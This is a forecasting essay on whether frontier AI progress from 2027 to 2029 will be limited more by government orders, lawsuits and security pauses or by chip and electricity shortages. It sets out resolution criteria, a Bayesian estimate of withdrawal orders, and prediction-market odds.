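Forecasters can classify delays in obtaining computing power with the same test they use for blocked data centres. A delay counts as political if the chips are available but a permit is missing, and as a chip shortage if the site is ready but the chips are missing. If both are missing, the averaging rule applies. Chinese developers need a separate record because US export controls constantly affect their chip supply.

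### Eight questions for 2027 to 2029

These questions cover events from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029, and evidence published by the end of 2030 counts. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, or their successors. A frontier model is one that its developer describes as its most capable at the time, released or not. Forecasters resolve each question using official documents and company statements or, failing those, matching reports from two established news organisations.

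1. Will a US government order take a frontier model away from customers? The order must be legally binding and must end access for at least seven days in a row for customers who already had it. Requests that the developer could lawfully refuse don't count. An order counts even if a court later overturns it.
2. Will a frontier model reach the public more than 60 days after its first outside users get it? The developer or a government must attribute the gap mainly to official review, a lawsuit or security. A model reaches the public when any adult in the United States can buy access to it, or to one that its developer describes as at least as capable.
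3. Will a court stop the training or sale of a frontier model? A US or EU court must order a developer to stop training it, stop selling it or delete it, and the order must stay in force for 30 days. Orders that only change features, such as age checks, don't count.
4. Will a single legal case cost a developer more than 5% of its annual revenue? The fine, damages or settlement must exceed 5% of revenue in the last four full quarters before a court or agency approves it. If the developer publishes no revenue of its own, its parent company's revenue applies.
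5. Will developers pause training for security at least four times, for more than 30 days each? Each pause must stop or postpone pretraining or RL for a frontier model, and the developer must give security, safety or alignment as the main reason. Each training run counts once.
6. Will rents for old chips rise sharply? The average of the Ornn Compute Price Index for Nvidia's H100 must be at least 25% higher in some quarter than in the same quarter a year earlier.
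7. Will a developer blame a lack of chips or electricity for delaying a frontier model by more than 30 days? It must do so in a filing to investors, in sworn testimony or in an official statement. Delays caused by permits or export controls don't count.
8. Will progress stall? Over some period of 12 months, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index must rise by less than half its average yearly rise in 2025 and 2026.

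Forecasters can check the thresholds by applying the legal and political questions to 2026. The answers on withdrawals and release gaps would both be yes, though only just for release gaps, because 63 days passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview for selected partners on 7 April and the launch of Fable 5. No court stopped the training or sale of a frontier model. Developers paused for security reasons for more than 30 days between one and three times, depending on how long OpenAI's holds lasted.

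The answer to the penalty question depends heavily on which year's revenue forecasters use. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals 33% of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, a figure Mowshowitz quotes. The settlement equals about 8% of Anthropic's revenue in the four quarters before the judge approved it in July 2026, and about 4% of its $35 billion in revenue over the year to September. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, according to 刘. At that rate, a penalty of about $1.3 billion would be 5% of its annual revenue.

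The chip question uses an old chip because newer chips normally push down rental prices for older ones. A sharp rise would therefore be good evidence of a shortage. The Ornn index tracks actual rental transactions, and traders already rely on it. Polymarket (2026), a prediction market where people bet on events, announced a six-figure trade that settled using the index in June.

| Question | Yes favours | No favours |
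|---|---|---|
| Compelled withdrawal | Law, security and politics, for releases | Neither much, since developers may be obeying requests |
| Release gap over 60 days | Law, security and politics, for releases | Computing power, money and research |
| Court order against training or sale | Law, security and politics, strongly if it stops training | Neither much |
| Penalty over 5% of revenue | Neither, unless the developer also cuts its plans | Neither much |
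| Four security pauses | Law, security and politics, for training | Computing power, money and research |
| Rising chip rents | Computing power, money and research | Law, security and politics, weakly |
| Developer blames chips or electricity | Computing power, money and research | Neither much, since companies rarely admit it |
| Stalled progress | Computing power, money and research, if the record shows few other delays | Neither |

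If the two kinds of limit cannot be separated because gains in capability lead to restrictions, most orders and pauses should come within a few months of a large jump in what models can do. That view loses support if they come just as often when progress is slow.

### How likely is another withdrawal?

Only one compelled withdrawal, the June 2026 order, is publicly known. To estimate the chance of another, suppose such orders arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per month that nobody knows. A forecaster can describe uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, a curve with two settings called shape and rate. A shape of 0.5 and a rate of 0 assume very little before looking at the record. Each order then adds 1 to the shape, and each month of the record adds 1 to the rate. After one order in T months:

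λ ~ Gamma(1.5, T)

If λ were known, the chance of no order in the next 12 months would be e^(−12λ). Averaging this over the distribution gives (T / (T + 12))^1.5, so:

P(at least one order in 12 months) = 1 − (T / (T + 12))^1.5

Replacing 12 with 36 gives the chance over three years.

| Record starts in | T (months) | Chance within 12 months | Chance within 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, with ChatGPT | 48 | 28% | 57% |
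| December 2024 | 24 | 46% | 75% |
| December 2025 | 12 | 65% | 88% |

People on both sides can accept the formula and the single order. They disagree about whether the three quiet years from 2023 to 2025 are evidence about 2027. Those years are evidence if the government's willingness to act has stayed roughly the same, but not if the situation changed in 2026 because models became good at hacking and officials learned that one letter could take a product off the market. Lambert's "one-way door" implies a short window, while somebody who attributes the order to Anthropic's bad relations with the administration would use a long one. Choosing the window therefore means taking a position on whether politics has become a limit, which the formula can't settle.

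The 12-month window is also biased, since people choose it partly because it contains the order. Starting the record the day after the order leaves nearly six months with no orders, which gives 1 − (6/18)^0.5, or about 42%.

More data would bring the two sides closer. If another 12 months pass without an order, the estimate from the long window falls to 24% and the one from the short window to 46%, which narrows the gap from 36 percentage points to 22.

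### What forecasters have predicted so far

In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave very different odds on similar-sounding events. In mid-June, *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, stood at 52% for a new restriction by the end of the year. At about the same time, Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* stood at 40%, and bettors on another Manifold question gave a 20% chance that something comparable to Anthropic's withdrawal would happen to an OpenAI model. In early July, Polymarket's traders gave a 31% chance that the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*.

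The forecasts differ partly because the questions have different terms. The 52% question counts any new binding restriction on an American model, even if it only bans serving that model to China and a court later strikes it down. The 40% question excludes voluntary compliance, so OpenAI's 12-day wait for GPT-5.6 would not count. The 20% question was deliberately written to avoid legal detail, so people could disagree about whether that wait counts.

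These markets were also tiny. On the 52% question, one automated trader reported that a bet of 146 units of play money moved the price from 50% to about 57%. No second order had become public by early December, which is mild evidence for the lower estimates.

The most carefully argued forecast comes from FutureSearch, which in July gave a 12% chance that a developer other than Anthropic would receive a comparable order by the end of 2026, 20% by mid-2027 and 30% by the end of 2027. It gave low numbers mainly because the other developers cooperate more with the government. It expected the risk to grow because officials now have a precedent and every model has safeguards that somebody can bypass. If 2026 ends without such an order, the forecast implies about a 20% chance for 2027, calculated as (30 − 12) / (100 − 12). That is compatible with the 28% from the long window, since the forecast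 excludes Anthropic, which has quarrelled most with Washington.

Forecasts of training pauses have changed far more. One Metaculus question asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time, for safety reasons. A copy of the question on Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 12% in May 2025. By that October, Metaculus forecasters had lowered their estimate to 0.1%. None of the three companies announced such a pause before the deadline, but OpenAI announced its partial pause less than eight months after it.

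A year later, on 10 October, traders put the chance of a pause that month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). On 26 October Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) called a pause. A trader who had bet against a pause could argue that delaying the start of a run does not count as one.

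Similar problems have spoiled other questions. Bettors had staked nearly $3 million on when Anthropic would release Mythos. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that after the company launched Fable 5, Polymarket added a condition that any model officially described as "Mythos-class" would count, which infuriated people who had bet on other dates. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that a model had passed 10^26 operations. Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question. A question that relies on an official finding needs a second source in case officials never issue a finding.

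The Pentagon dispute shows that a question about one event can end up covering two after betting starts. In March 2026, the market probability that Anthropic's supply-chain designation would stand was 28%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. One court has since struck down one designation, and a different court has upheld the other, so people who bet either way could claim to have been right.

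Markets on release dates attract much more money. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. In late March 2026, traders gave GPT-5.5 an 89% chance of coming out by June, according to PredictMarketCap, and it came out by then. Companies are trying to stop employees from betting on what they know about launches. If some employees do so anyway, a sudden fall in the price could be an early sign of an unannounced delay.

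Legislation attracts little interest by comparison. In early June, traders on the exchange Kalshi gave a 17% chance that a federal law regulating AI would pass by 1 January 2027, and bet $31 on the question in a day, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*.

Bengio and colleagues, who drew on forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, think AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. They mention shortages of data and energy as possible causes of a slowdown. This fits the view that technical limits still matter most, although they offer these shortages only as examples.

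### Forecasting what would have happened otherwise

Even a perfect count of orders and pauses can't show how much they slowed developers. In the worked example, forecasters would record a 30-day government review as 30 days, although the release would come no sooner without it. The count can also understate the government's influence. If every developer obeys informal requests because it fears an order, forecasters would count no orders even though the government decides every release date.

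Conditional forecasts get closer to what matters. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. FutureSearch made a set of them in June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, by asking when and how it would return under each of four explanations for the order:

| Reason for the order | Probability | Median return date for US users | Chance of a much weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
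| Sincere mistake | 10% | 3 July | 14% |
| Dangerous capability | 8% | 18 September | 58% |
| Fear of foreign access | 30% | 9 July | 21% |
| Political leverage | 52% | 9 July | 22% |

The forecast's overall median return date for Fable 5 was 9 July, and the model came back on 1 July. The forecast correctly predicted a negotiated compromise but wrongly predicted that foreign customers would stay locked out for the rest of the year. The return date revealed little about the government's motive, because three of the four explanations implied a return in early July. The return of a much weaker model would have been more informative. By these numbers, it would have raised the probability of the dangerous-capability explanation from 8% to about 20%.

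The same method could compare expected progress with and without a government order, but the difference would be misleading if orders tend to follow fast progress. Suppose half of all years are fast, with a gain of 20 points on a capability index, and half are slow, with a gain of 10. Governments issue orders in 60% of fast years and 20% of slow ones, and the orders have no effect on research. The average gain is then 17.5 points in years with an order and 13.3 in years without one, so orders would wrongly appear to speed up research.

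Events make better tests when their timing or outcome has little to do with progress in improving models. The pending decision on whether to rehear Anthropic's appeal is a good candidate because it depends on judges, not on how well Claude performs. Forecasters could record their expectations for Anthropic's sales and releases just before and just after the decision. A market on Anthropic's value at listing allowed a similar comparison in February. Astral Codex Ten describes how it fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the Pentagon announced the designation, then recovered within days. Traders evidently decided the designation would cost the company little.

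The best evidence would be the developers' own schedules. Every quarter, evaluators inside each company could record its planned training and release dates, along with the reason for any change, and publish the records a year later. Forecasters could then measure delays against the company's actual plans, and year-old plans would reveal few secrets. Because a plan may already include time for an expected review, the evaluators would also need to ask what the dates would be without one.
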